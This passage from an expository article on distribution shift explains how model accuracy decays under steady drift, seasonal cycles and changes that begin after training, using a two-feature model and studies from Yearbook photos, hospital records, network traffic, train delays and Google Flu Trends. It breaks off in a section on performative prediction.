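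Results on Amazon Reviews were similar. Every text model except a separate set of frozen encoders was built on the same frozen language model, RoBERTa. Recurrent networks, which read a review word by word, had the lowest in-distribution error, with a mean squared error as low as 0.680 when every star rating counted equally. Their error grew by up to 0.128 on later reviews. A plain network that averaged the word representations, ignoring their order, started at about 0.761 and worsened by 0.075 to 0.089. Averaged over all future periods, the best recurrent network still did better than the best network that ignored word order, at 0.797 against 0.834, although Holzinger and Colletti write that the ranking inverts far enough into the future. The recurrent networks did end up behind when models were trained only on the first half of 2014, at 1.101 against 0.993.

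On arXiv, no family started with an advantage. The models trained on the RoBERTa representations all reached an in-distribution AUC between 97.2% and 98.1% and lost between 2.7 and 3.4 points. Most of the frozen encoders lost a similar amount, but two, DeBERTa-v3 and ELECTRA, lost 6.5 and 7.3 points.

### Do the best features age fastest?

Holzinger and Colletti attribute the pattern to the features that each kind of network extracts. A network with strong built-in assumptions about where to find patterns picks up the features that best separate the classes in its training years. On Yearbook these include details tied to hairstyles, clothing and image quality, which become less predictive as fashions and cameras change. On arXiv the frozen language model already encodes a paper's topic, so no family of networks finds features that the others miss, and none relies on period-specific features.

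They support this with maps of the pixels that most affect each network's output. When they extended training from 1950 to 1970, the influential pixels for the convolutional network shrank from a scatter over the cheeks and mouth to two spots at the eyes. For the multilayer perceptron, they stayed spread over the whole frame, including the background. The maps show that the convolutional network relies on a small region, but not that this region ages faster than the rest of the picture.

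A simpler explanation follows from the two-feature model. When the true weight of U falls by a fraction p from its learned value m, the gain from U drops from m² to m²(1 − 2p), a loss of 2pm². If every feature faded at the same relative rate, the most useful features would still lose the most in absolute terms. A model that leads because it uses strong features would then show the largest decay, even if its features faded no faster than those of other models. The Yearbook scores fit this explanation at least as well. As a share of their lead over guessing, the convolutional networks lost slightly less than the perceptrons and much less than DINOv3-S.

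Model size also matters. Holzinger and Colletti caution that they did not match the families for capacity, and that on Yearbook the smallest perceptron, convolutional network and residual network (a deeper relative of the convolutional network) decay less than their larger versions. The gap between families also varied with size. The convolutional network lost 5 points more than the perceptron at just under 100,000 parameters, but 1.5 points more at about two million. They call the study descriptive rather than mechanistic because they did not isolate the cues responsible, and they ran no formal significance tests.

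The average future score also gives more weight to early training cutoffs. Each cutoff contributes one cell to the in-distribution score, but the earliest Yearbook cutoff contributes 103 cells to the future score and the second-to-last contributes one. If the matrix is full, three-quarters of the future cells belong to models trained on the earlier half of the intervals. Part of the measured decay therefore reflects how little data those models were trained on. Comparing scores for a single training cutoff avoids this and changes the ranking. For models trained up to 1944, frozen encoders lost 21.4 points on average and convolutional networks lost 16.7.

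Single rows have a different weakness, because some years are harder than others. For models trained up to 1978, the average decay was negative in every family, meaning that accuracy rose. The largest convolutional network scored 85.9% on 1978 and 91.4% on the years after it. Yearbook contains real ageing, but accuracy doesn't fall steadily across the century.

The text results are also affected by data from the future. RoBERTa dates from 2019, so a model "trained up to 2000" on arXiv papers uses word representations learned from much later text. This probably makes the decay on arXiv look smaller than it would have been for a model built in 2000.

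### Learning to extrapolate

The extra feature tU works when someone has already assumed that the weight changes linearly over time. Research on *temporal domain generalization* tries to learn the weight's path from the data instead. *FreKoo++* (2026) formally defines the task, in which a learner receives datasets in time order and must produce a model for the next period, or for any chosen future date, without any data from that time.

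The methods differ in what they extrapolate. *CODA* (Chang, Chuang and colleagues, 2023) describes two earlier methods that work on the model. Gradient Interpolation trains a network so that its predictions remain accurate a short way into the future, and DRAIN uses a recurrent network to forecast the predictor's parameters. Chang and colleagues forecast the data instead. They first tried to generate the next period's dataset feature by feature, but a classifier trained on the result did worse than both earlier methods on the dataset used for this trial. Their full method forecasts the correlations between features and generates examples that match them. They note that these correlations become a weak guide when there are many features. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) adjusts how the model represents each feature according to the date.

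Helli and colleagues introduced Drift-Resilient TabPFN, which learns from millions of artificial examples how to extrapolate. It builds on TabPFN, a neural network that takes an entire training table as input and predicts the outcomes of new rows in a single pass, without further fitting. TabPFN is trained beforehand on synthetic tables, each generated by a random structural causal model.

Helli and colleagues made the equations of these causal models change over time. For each synthetic table, they selected a few causal links to drift. A second random causal model took the date as input and returned the shift in strength for each of those links, so several links could move together along a curved path. They then trained the network to predict rows from later dates, given labelled rows from earlier ones. After training on about 30 million such tables, it could make predictions for a later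 period in a real table with dates. On one synthetic problem with moving clusters, given data from four periods, it shifted its decision boundary correctly for the next three, while ordinary TabPFN mostly kept its old boundary.

They tested it on 18 datasets, each split by time at three randomly chosen points. The table compares it with the best competing method on each measure. *Calibration error* is the average gap between a predictor's stated confidence and how often it is right, so lower is better.

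| Score on later periods | Synthetic: best rival | Synthetic: Drift-Resilient TabPFN | Real: best rival | Real: Drift-Resilient TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.665 | 0.754 | 0.712 | 0.736 |
| AUC | 0.749 | 0.844 | 0.820 | 0.822 |
| Calibration error | 0.164 | 0.126 | 0.083 | 0.062 |

The gains are large on synthetic data and much smaller on real data, where the difference in AUC is well within the error bars. The best competing method by AUC on the real datasets was ordinary TabPFN without any dates. Helli and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the stronger shifts in their synthetic problems and partly to the complexity of real ones, which makes them harder to extrapolate. The improvement in calibration held up better on real data. The network became less confident about periods further ahead, which is useful even when it can't predict the direction in which the weights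 will change.

*When to Trust a PFN* reports a harsher test. Across 15 comparisons, the drift-trained version was 1.4 points less accurate on shifted data than ordinary TabPFN, and it lost 8 points on a dataset that shifted from photographs to drawings and paintings. Most of the shifts were between hospitals, artistic styles or forest elevations rather than over time, and a method designed for smooth change has no reason to handle them well. The one dataset split by date, a bank's telemarketing calls before and after the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008, showed a gain of 0.1 points. That change was also abrupt, so the test provides little evidence about steady drift, but it does show how much accuracy the method loses or fails to gain under other kinds of drift.

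Extrapolation works much better when the path is regular. *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026) tested its method, LoTiC, on two interlocking crescents of points that rotate by 18 degrees at each step. After training on 15 steps, LoTiC correctly classified more than 97% of the points in the next five. On handwritten digits rotated in the same way, its error was less than half that of the strongest competing method. In both problems, the future steps continue the past ones exactly, like the line g(t) before it bends.

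Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tried straight-line extrapolation on records without a known path, including news articles, satellite images, Yearbook and arXiv. They trained a network on successive periods and saved its weights after each one. They then estimated the future weights from the last two sets:

future weights = latest weights + α × (latest weights − previous weights).

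With α = 1, this continues the last step at the same pace, and it did worse than keeping the latest weights. To find out why, they chose α for news summarization using future data, which no real forecaster would have. The best value was often below one and sometimes negative, which means moving back towards the older weights. Part of the difficulty is that many different settings of a large network's weights compute the same function, so the difference between two saved versions need not reflect any change in the world. Starting each period's training from the previous period's weights reduced the problem, but none of the methods they tried consistently beat the latest model.

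Of those methods, the one that takes the least compute shrinks all the latest weights by a common factor. It lowered the error on the news tasks but did poorly on the image and classification datasets. Madaan and colleagues attribute the gains to reduced overconfidence, because the weights had grown with each round of training. Shrinking can also help against drift. In the two-feature model, multiplying the weight of U by 0.9 takes it from 0.74 to 0.67, which lowers the excess error in month 36 from 0.240 to 0.173. But the same factor also shrinks the weight of S, which was correct. If that weight is 1, shrinking it adds 0.01 to the error every month, whether or not U drifts.

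## Seasonal cycles: a feature whose value comes and goes

Under steady drift, an outdated weight stays outdated. In a seasonal cycle the old value returns, so data from last January may be a better guide to next January than data from last month. Whether a predictor can use this depends on how much of the cycle its training window covers. The window may cover several whole cycles, part of one, or only a single phase, such as one month or a run of weekdays, in which case the training data contain none of the cycle's variation.

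In the two-feature model, let the true weight of U be

g(t) = cos(2πt/12),

with t counted in months from a peak. The weight is 1 at the peak, 0 three months later, −1 after six months and 1 again after twelve. U could be how much warmer a day is than usual for the month, and Y the demand for electricity. Where people use both air conditioning and electric heating, an unusually warm day raises demand in summer and lowers it in winter.

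### Several whole cycles

Suppose the training window covers 24 months. The positive and negative months cancel, so g averages 0 and least squares gives U a weight of 0. The predictor's excess error in month t is then g(t)², which is 1 at the peak and trough, 0 at the two crossings, and 0.5 on average.

U carries information in ten months out of twelve, but the program discards it. Pooled over the two years, U and Y are uncorrelated, so an engineer who screens features by correlation would drop U even earlier. A random split wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the average gain from U is m², which is 0. Collecting ten more years of data wouldn't change the weight.

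The repair is to let the weight depend on the calendar. The engineer adds two features, U·cos(2πt/12) and U·sin(2πt/12), so that the weight on U becomes

w(t) = α + β cos(2πt/12) + γ sin(2πt/12).

Least squares gives α = 0, β = 1 and γ = 0, and the only excess error left is the estimation error of the extra weights. The model needs the sine term because the engineer doesn't know when the peak falls. A cosine that peaks φ months later equals cos(2πφ/12) times the original cosine plus sin(2πφ/12) times the sine, so the two weights can reproduce any peak date and any height. A cycle with a sharper shape, such as a short holiday rush, needs more sine and cosine pairs, with periods of six months, four months and so on.

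The calendar terms help a linear model only if they multiply U. As a separate feature, cos(2πt/12) shifts every prediction in a given month by the same amount. Y averages zero in every month of this model, so least squares gives that feature a weight of 0 and the average excess error stays at 0.5. A decision tree or a neural network can construct the product itself if it has the month as an input, but a linear model cannot.

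### Part of a cycle

Now suppose the window covers only the five months around the peak. The true weights are 0.50, 0.87, 1, 0.87 and 0.50, and the fitted weight on U is their average, 0.746. Inside the window, including U lowers the average excess error from 0.60 to 0.04. At the trough, six months after the peak, including U raises the excess error from 1 to (−1 − 0.746)² = 3.05.

By the half-weight rule, U helps when its true weight is above 0.37. Over a year, this happens only in the five months of the training window, and U does harm in the other seven.

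| Training window | Learned weight of U | Average excess error over a whole year |
|---|---|---|
| Whole years | 0 | 0.50 |
| Five months around the peak | 0.75 | 1.06 |
| Peak month only | 1 | 1.50 |
| Month 3 only | 0 | 0.50 |
| Whole years, with calendar terms | follows g(t) | close to 0 |

The guidance for *dashi* (2026), a Python library for characterising dataset shift, warns that a sample dominated by one season can bias both feature importance and validation scores. It recommends balanced seasonal sampling, along with calendar features where they make clinical sense. In the two-feature model, balanced sampling without calendar features lowers the average excess error from 1.06 to 0.50 by making the predictor ignore U.

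Calendar terms can make up for a five-month training window if the cycle is exactly a twelve-month wave and nothing else changes. With 100 examples a month, the three weights α, β and γ are then accurate enough that the expected excess error at the trough is about 0.14. But an engineer with five months of data can't know that nothing else changes. Adding the term tU to allow for steady drift raises the expected excess error at the trough to about 10, ten times the error from leaving U out of the model. Over those five months a straight line and a sine wave have almost the same shape, so least squares can't reliably separate the drift from the cycle. With two whole years of data, the same four terms forecast equally far past the window with an error of about 0.005.

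Koumar, Hynek and colleagues (2026) found the same obstacle in real records. *CESNET-TimeSeries26* publishes 995 days of traffic from the network that connects Czech universities and research institutions. The yearly rhythm was stronger than the weekly one for 96.8% of the 280 institutions they analysed. For one university, they trained forecasting models on windows of different lengths, with and without an annual term, and forecast the next 28 days. The annual term made the forecasts worse until the window held one complete year, and improved them from then on.

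The errors below are scaled against a simple benchmark forecast, and lower is better.

| Training history | Annual term | Median scaled error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 weeks | no | 1.37 |
| Two years | no | 1.39 |
| Two years | yes | 0.87 |

More than doubling the history did not improve the model until it had a term that could use the extra data. Here the level of traffic varies rather than the weight of a feature, but the same arithmetic applies because a level is the weight on a feature that always equals 1. Koumar and colleagues also had trouble separating trend from season. Daily traffic grew by 0.85 terabytes a year, while the summer break reduced it by 5.38 terabytes. Over 40 weeks the growth came to about 0.65 terabytes, less than the uncertainty in their seasonal estimates.

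Two of their other results limit what calendar terms can do. First, the university's vacation traffic was roughly 10%, 13% and 16% of its usual level in three successive cycles, so a fixed calendar weight would become outdated. Second, seasonal patterns differed greatly between institutions. In summer, about a third of them fell below half of their term-time traffic, while another third stayed level or rose, so one seasonal curve fitted to the whole network would describe few of its members.

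### Calendar information inside neural networks

A neural network can in principle learn a seasonal cycle without help if the date can be inferred from its features. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, found that this often doesn't happen. For an insurance dataset from TabReD, a collection of eight industrial datasets with timestamps, they measured how much the cases from each day differed from those of every other day. In the raw data, days a week or a year apart were similar, and the difference between days grew slowly with the time between them. They then repeated the measurement on the values computed inside a trained network. These values still weakly separated weekdays from weekends, but the yearly cycle, the differences among weekdays and the trend were gone.

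Their repair turns the timestamp t into a set of waves, a *Fourier embedding*:

Fourier(t, T) = [sin(2πkt/T), cos(2πkt/T)] for k = 1, 2, …, K.

T is the length of a cycle, and the values used were a year, a month, a week and a day. The waves have period T when k = 1. Higher values of k give faster waves, which together can trace sharper shapes. A learned layer mixes the waves and sets negative results to zero. The engineer can also append the standardised timestamp to capture a trend. The network receives all this alongside its ordinary features and has to learn which features the calendar should modify.

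Cai and Ye tested the embedding on a plain network, on MLP-PLR (a network that already expands each number into waves) and on ModernNCA, which predicts from similar training cases. The table gives the average change in score compared with using no timestamp.

| How the model receives the time | Plain network | MLP-PLR | ModernNCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One raw number | −0.04% | −0.06% | −0.04% |
| Year, month, day, hour, minute and second | −0.70% | −0.15% | −0.32% |
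| Fourier embedding | +1.31% | +0.01% | +0.30% |

Raw timestamps slightly hurt performance, probably because timestamps in the test period are larger than any in training and the number alone doesn't show that a season has recurred.

The 1.31% gain is weaker evidence about seasons than it looks. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data*, a later paper by Cai and Ye, reports the scores for each dataset. Most of the gain came from Russian house prices, where the error fell by 8%. The other seven datasets gained about 0.35% on average, and the weather dataset, which has the clearest yearly pattern, gained 0.3%. The improvement on house prices could come from the trend term as much as from any cycle.

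The later paper builds the multiplication into the model. A small network takes the date embedding and outputs a scale, a shift and a bending factor for each feature, so a feature's influence can grow and shrink with the calendar, as U's does under w(t). This raised the plain network's score by 2.09% on average and cut the weather error by 1.2%. Adjusting only the raw inputs gave 87% of the full gain, which fits the idea that the useful step is rescaling each feature by date before the network combines them.

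Some models get the season from recent history instead. Time-series foundation models are networks trained on a large collection of series, which then forecast a new series from its past values without further training. In *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, Kreusel, Beichter and colleagues (2026) gave four such models the hour, the weekday and a public-holiday marker on nine hourly datasets about energy, transport, traffic and water. On ordinary days, these features added little for three of the four models. Each forecast drew on 49 weeks of history, which already included many daily and weekly cycles.

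On holidays the calendar mattered much more. Without calendar input, the scaled error of the Chronos-2 model was 2.23 on holidays and 0.64 on other days. The best form of calendar input cut the holiday error to 1.23. A 49-week history is also slightly too short to include the same holiday a year earlier. The form of the input made a large difference. Giving the TiRex-2 model a separate yes-or-no input for each hour and weekday, plus a holiday marker, made its holiday forecasts worse than giving it no calendar (2.26 against 2.16). Giving it the average past value for that hour and weekday, with holidays counted as Sundays, cut the error to 1.23.

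### One month at a time

When the training window covers only one phase of the cycle, the learned weight is that month's g. If the two-feature model is trained at the peak, it gives U a weight of 1, and its excess error at the trough is 4. If it is trained three months later, it gives U a weight of 0. Averaged over all training months, including U lowers the squared error by 0.5 within the training month but raises it by 0.5 over the whole year.

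The closest real case is a study of train delays, *Predicting Delayed Train Trajectories on the Dutch Railway Network* (Bao, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari, 2026). It divided services from 2019 to 2024 into months and predicted, for each connection between neighbouring stations, whether more than about 26% of that month's trains would be late or cancelled. The study trained XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on one month and tested it either on other connections in the same month or on later months. It measured performance by balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rates on delayed and undelayed connections, for which guessing gives 0.5.

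| Features | Same month | Later months |
|---|---|---|
| Weather only | 0.573 | 0.501 |
| Network layout and service volume | 0.611 | 0.574 |
| Network layout, service volume and weather | 0.630 | 0.556 |

Weather improved the predictions within a month and worsened them afterwards, as U does. Bao and colleagues also ranked the features each month by how much they contributed to the predictions. The ranks of weather features changed a lot. The rank correlation between one month and the next averaged 0.45 when the model had only weather, and was negative in some months. For operational features, such as distance and train type, it averaged 0.83.

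The study doesn't establish that the effect of weather on delays changes with the seasons, and Bao and colleagues say that their measurements leave the cause open. The distribution of the weather values also differed significantly between neighbouring months in 85% of comparisons, against 7% or less for each of the other groups of features. Soil temperature, for example, was nearly uniform across the country within a month and then shifted everywhere at once. A model trained on one month could use only the small differences between stations, and by the next month every station might lie outside the range the model had learned from. The model could then fail because of covariate shift and a badly fitted rule, even if P(Y|X) stayed the same.

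The share of connections that counted as delayed also varied by month, from 10% to 90%. Even when delay was defined relative to each month's typical level, the score for the weather features still fell from 0.577 to 0.500. A rule with no model, which repeats each connection's result from the previous month, scored 0.808. Repeating the result from the same month a year earlier scored 0.719, so a connection's recent record was a better guide than its season.

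### Weekdays and weekends

A weekly cycle allows a cleaner experiment than a yearly one, because each phase repeats many times within a few months and a researcher can remove one phase. In *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) did this with road traffic. They tested two foundation models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, on three datasets without further training. On two of the datasets, weekend forecasts were about as accurate as weekday ones or much better. The exception was LargeST-SD, a year of vehicle counts from 716 sensors, where Chronos-2's error rose by 29% at weekends, although by their severity scores the weekend shift was the mildest in that dataset.

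They tried several repairs and, for comparison, trained Graph WaveNet, a network that learns how traffic at one sensor affects traffic at others, on different selections of days. Each error is the average miss, in vehicles per 15 minutes, on the same weekend forecasts.

| Model | Training data or repair | Weekend error |
|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet | All weekdays | 24.67 |
| Graph WaveNet | Weekdays, cut to the size of the weekend set | 29.27 |
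| Graph WaveNet | Weekends only | 15.60 |
| Graph WaveNet | Mixed days, same size as the weekend set | 15.35 |
| Chronos-2 | No repair | 26.14 |
| Chronos-2 | Test-time adaptation | 27.80 |
| Choice of model by timestamp | Historical average at weekends | 21.57 |

Including weekends in the training data, while keeping the number of examples the same, cut the error almost in half, from 29.27 to 15.35. Training on all the weekdays, about two and a half times as many examples, reduced the error only to 24.67. Graph WaveNet trained on the full mixed dataset had an error of 16.21, no better than with the small mixed sample.

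The two-feature model explains why more weekdays could not close the gap. Let the true weight of U be g₁ on weekdays and g₂ at weekends. After training on n weekday examples, the expected excess error at weekends is

(g₂ − g₁)² + 1/n.

More weekday data reduces 1/n, the uncertainty about the weekday weight, but does not change (g₂ − g₁)². Only weekend examples contain information about g₂.

This model doesn't fully explain the good result for mixed days. If weekends make up two-sevenths of the sample, a pooled weight moves two-sevenths of the way from g₁ to g₂, which leaves (5/7)², or 51%, of the squared gap on weekends. Graph WaveNet did as well on mixed days as on weekends alone, so it must have learned something close to separate rules for weekdays and weekends. It could probably distinguish the two from its inputs, which include recent readings from every sensor.

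*Test-time adaptation* adjusts a model to each new input as it arrives, which is meant to remove the need for weekend examples. Bishi and colleagues added a small set of adjustable weights to Chronos-2 and updated them with one training step on the recent history before each forecast. They had tuned the starting point of this procedure on weekdays. The procedure reduced the loss by 13.1% on weekdays but increased it by 8.3% at weekends, so the added weights had learned how to adjust to weekdays.

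The failure was almost entirely on Saturdays, when Chronos-2's error was 67% above its weekday level, compared with 2% above on Sundays. The length of the history probably explains this. Chronos-2 received 512 readings, a little over five days, so its history on a Saturday misses nearly all of the previous weekend, while on a Sunday it includes Saturday. A history longer than a week would test this explanation. Bishi and colleagues shortened the history instead, and the error rose to 26.80 with 48 hours and 29.76 with 24.

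Using the date did help. Whether a forecast falls on a weekend is known in advance, so they chose among Chronos-2, TimesFM and a plain historical average separately for weekdays and weekends, using validation data from each. This led them to use Chronos-2 for weekdays and the historical average for weekends, which lowered the weekend error to 21.57. That is still well above the 16.21 of a network trained on all days, and the method still needs labelled weekend data to make the choice.

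### When a missing season costs little

Leaving out a season doesn't always do this much damage. *Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* (2026) compares a neural network that simulates the atmosphere with a second version trained on August and October but never on January. The researchers compared each version's January error with its own August error, which mostly removes the effect of other differences in the two versions' settings. For forecasts 6 to 24 hours ahead, the January penalty was 4–11% larger for wind and 7–19% larger for temperature in the version that wasn't trained on January. The physics of air is the same in January as in August, so the missing month is closer to covariate shift than to a weight that changes sign.

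*Load Forecasting for Households and Energy Communities* (2025) found even less effect. Its models were trained on three quarters of 2013 and tested on the fourth, and their errors in forecasting electricity use were similar whichever quarter was held out. This test is easier than real forecasting, because the models trained on later quarters as well as earlier ones, and autumn may resemble spring closely enough to stand in for it. A predictor trained from January to March and used in July would have no similar season in its training data.

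## Late-onset divergence: a change that begins after training ends

An engineer can find a seasonal cycle by using a longer record, and a steady drift by comparing early months with late ones. Neither method helps when a feature's weight stays constant throughout the training window and changes afterwards, because the data that would show the change don't exist yet when training ends.

### Two worlds with the same past

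Suppose two worlds both follow the two-feature model. The true weight of U is 1 in every month in the first world, while in the second it is 1 through month 30 and −1 afterwards. An engineer trains a predictor on months 1 to 24. S, U and Y have the same joint distribution in both worlds during those months, so any dataset the engineer might collect is equally likely in either. The same dataset produces the same trained weights whichever world it came from, and any statistical test on it gives the same result.

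The engineer still has to choose a weight w for U. From month 31 the excess error is (1 − w)² if the link has held and (−1 − w)² if it has reversed.

| Weight on U | Excess error if the link holds | Excess error if it reverses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only a weight of 0 on U keeps the error down to 1 in both worlds, so an engineer who wants a guarantee has to drop U. Doing so gives an excess error of 1 in every month in which the link holds. The argument also proves too much, because nothing in months 1 to 24 shows that S is more dependable than U. An engineer who drops U on these grounds should drop S as well, which leaves a predictor that uses no features.

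Anything better requires a probability that the change has happened. If that probability is p, the expected excess error is

(1 − p)(1 − w)² + p(1 + w)²,

which is smallest at w = 1 − 2p. For p = 0.1, the best weight is 0.8 and the expected excess error is 0.36, compared with 0.40 at full weight and 1 without U. Full weight beats dropping U as long as p is below a quarter. The engineer may have good grounds for a value of p. The hospital may have signed a contract for new software, or similar features may have failed every few years. But such facts come from outside the 24 months of data. Methods that search for stable features have the same limit, because they can only compare past periods with one another.

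Steady drift and seasonal cycles also require an assumption about the future, but in those cases the training data contain a change that the engineer can extrapolate. With late-onset divergence, the training data contain no such change, so a constant weight fits them best.

### What happens in month 31

Least squares gives U a weight of 1. Suppose the engineer distrusts random splits and instead validates the predictor on months 25 to 30, all later than the training data. The excess error is 0 in those months, but in month 31 it jumps to 4 if the link reverses or to 1 if the link vanishes.

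| Months | Link reverses: with U | Link reverses: without U | Link vanishes: with U | Link vanishes: without U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–24 (training) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 25–30 (validation) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 31 onwards | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

After the link reverses, U loses 3 a month, so two months erase its entire gain from the six validation months. If the link vanishes instead, this takes six months.

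Retraining helps, but how quickly depends on how much old data the engineer keeps. Suppose each month's outcomes are known by the end of the month and the engineer retrains every month. After a reversal, U keeps doing harm until its weight falls from 1 to 0. This happens by month 34 if the engineer trains on the latest six months, and by month 43 with the latest 24 months. If the engineer keeps all the data, it takes 30 bad months to balance the 30 good ones, so U does harm until month 61. Any delay in the outcomes makes these dates later.

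A late-onset change can start in the world itself, in how people record it, in the relationship between a proxy and its target, or in how people use the predictor.

### A pandemic

*Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* (Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues, 2021) describes a case that closely matches the example. The researchers used records of 82,402 attendances at the emergency department of Southampton General Hospital in England, from April 2019 to April 2020, to predict on arrival whether a patient would be admitted to hospital. They trained XGBoost on the earliest 40,309 attendances and tested it on 37,367 later ones from before the COVID-19 outbreak, which correspond to months 25 to 30 in the example, and on 4,726 from the pandemic.

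The AUC was stable from week to week before the pandemic, at 0.856, and fell to 0.826 during it. The model therefore lost about 8% of its advantage over guessing, which is far from a reversal. The AUC showed no clear decline in the first weeks of March 2020, although fewer patients were walking in and the average age had already risen. The extra errors were false alarms, in which the model predicted admission for patients who then went home. Duckworth and colleagues could not tell whether a change in the mix of patients or in the link between features and admission was responsible.

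A much larger study, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025), examines a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to find patients likely to die or enter hospital within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues kept the score's original weights, which came from 2016 data, and recalculated it for each December from 2016 to 2020, giving 27.8 million observations. They found no significant drift in any measure between the 2016 and 2018 scores. Between 2016 and 2020, the share of high-risk patients (the top tenth of scores) who died or entered hospital fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant 18,288 more false positives.

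Kolla and colleagues associate the drift with the pandemic, but their yearly counts make the timing less clear. The share was 18.4% for scores from December 2018, 15.7% for December 2019 and 14.2% for December 2020. The largest drop came between 2018 and 2019, and the outcomes for December 2019 were complete by March 2020, when the pandemic had only begun to disrupt American hospitals. Cancelled admissions in those last weeks may explain some of that drop, but probably not all.

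The cause of the fall is easier to identify than its date. Over the period, the proportion of all patients who died or entered hospital fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. The score always labels a tenth of patients as high risk, so when fewer patients have the outcome, more of the labels must be wrong. If the score had kept its 2016 hit rate and false-positive rate, the drop in outcomes alone would have lowered the share of correct high-risk labels from 18.3% to about 15%. Most of the fall was therefore due to prior probability shift, which updating the base rate can correct. This is consistent with Kolla and colleagues' finding that retraining the score without the features whose distributions had shifted most did not reduce the drift.

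A sudden event can also make prediction easier. The *dashi* library's developers used 2.57 million emergency calls from the Valencia region of Spain to train models that judge from a dispatcher's notes whether a life is at risk. They report unusually high scores on calls from 2020, whichever years the models had trained on. They attribute this to the lockdown, which cut accidents and routine emergencies and left a more uniform set of calls.

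### New software in an intensive-care unit

In 2008 Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced its intensive-care records software. The old system stored heart rate under the code 211 and the new one under 220045, and every other measurement also got a new code. Patients' physiology had not changed, but for a model that used the raw codes, every column it relied on was now empty, and it had learned nothing about the new columns.

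Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, measured the effect on 21,877 first stays in intensive care. Their models used data from the first 24 hours of each stay to predict whether the patient would die in the unit. For every test year from 2003, they trained on all earlier years. They did this once with the 181 raw measurements and once after clinical experts had grouped them into 68 categories, so that both heart-rate codes became "heart rate". The largest drop is the gap between the first test year and the worst later one.

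| Model | Average AUC, raw codes | Average AUC, expert categories | Largest drop, raw codes | Largest drop, expert categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM, a recurrent network | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D, a recurrent network built for missing values | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

With raw codes, the performance of all the models fell sharply in 2008, and most did not recover quickly even though the researchers retrained them every year on the full history. GRU-D began to recover after about two years of new records. Recovery was probably slow because the new codes had few examples at first, rather than because of the averaging seen in the two-feature model. Old and new codes have separate weights, so old data don't push the new weights in the wrong direction.

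The expert categories are an unusually easy fix because they require no new outcome data. Nobody could have written the mapping in 2005, because the new codes did not exist, but once the hospital had chosen its new system, an expert could have written it before the first patient arrived. Automatic methods did less well. Grouping the codes by the wording of their descriptions helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat but did not restore the performance of the other two models. Compressing the raw measurements into 68 combined variables worked worse than using them unchanged.

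Most researchers who used this dataset could not have seen the problem. To protect patients, the public version moves each patient's dates to somewhere between 2100 and 2200, so users had to split the records at random. Nestor and colleagues obtained the real years through restricted access. The random forest on raw codes scored 0.82 with a random split, which puts records from both systems into the training set, but averaged 0.76 over the real test years.

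The Valencia calls contain a similar break. At the end of 2014 the emergency service changed its protocols and its storage system, and models trained only on the 2014 calls did worse on other years than models trained on any other selection.

### Search queries as a stand-in for flu

Google Flu Trends, which began in 2008, estimated flu activity from Google searches. According to *Social media*, a review of tools for tracking outbreaks, Google compared 50 million common queries with past figures on flu-like illness from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It kept the 45 queries that matched best and combined them in a linear model. Early reports put the agreement with the CDC's figures at 97%.

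A search query is a proxy for flu. Flu makes people search for symptoms, but so do newspaper stories about it. As long as news coverage rises and falls with the illness, the two effects on searches are hard to tell apart. The selection method also favoured any query that is common every winter, since flu is too.

Google Flu Trends' search-based estimates diverged from actual flu activity at least twice. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* describes how the service missed the first wave of the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, which came outside the usual flu season. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) reports that Google updated the model that September with data from the start of the pandemic, and that the new version did better on the second wave. In the winter of 2012–13, the service greatly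 overestimated flu and placed the peak three weeks late. According to *The Parable of Google Flu*, *Nature* reported in February 2013 that the service's estimate of the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the CDC's. Google recalibrated the model again, and stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

The usual explanations for the overestimates are heavy news coverage and searches by people who had other illnesses with similar symptoms. Both are plausible, but separating them would require knowing why people searched.

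Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, judged the large errors mostly avoidable. The CDC's figures arrived only a week or two after Google's, and combining the two sources and recalibrating continually would have given much better estimates than either alone. This would have shortened each failure to a few weeks but could not have prevented it from starting, because the first bad estimates would still have come out before the CDC figures needed to correct them.

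*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* argues that the service's bad reputation is probably undeserved, because the best-known analysis followed an abnormal season with much larger errors than before. This is a fair point about the average season, but health agencies most need an early warning in abnormal seasons, when a proxy chosen for its fit to ordinary winters is least reliable.

### Predictions that change the outcome

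A bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay and raises the risk of default. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* when it influences the outcome it predicts. In their framework, each set of model weights θ has its own data distribution, D(θ), which results when people act on that model's predictions. The data from before deployment come from a different distribution, so the divergence begins when people start using the model.

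Their simplest example is a coin whose bias depends on a feature X, equal to 1 or −1, and on the model's weight θ for X:

P(Y = 1 | X) = ½ + μX + εθX.

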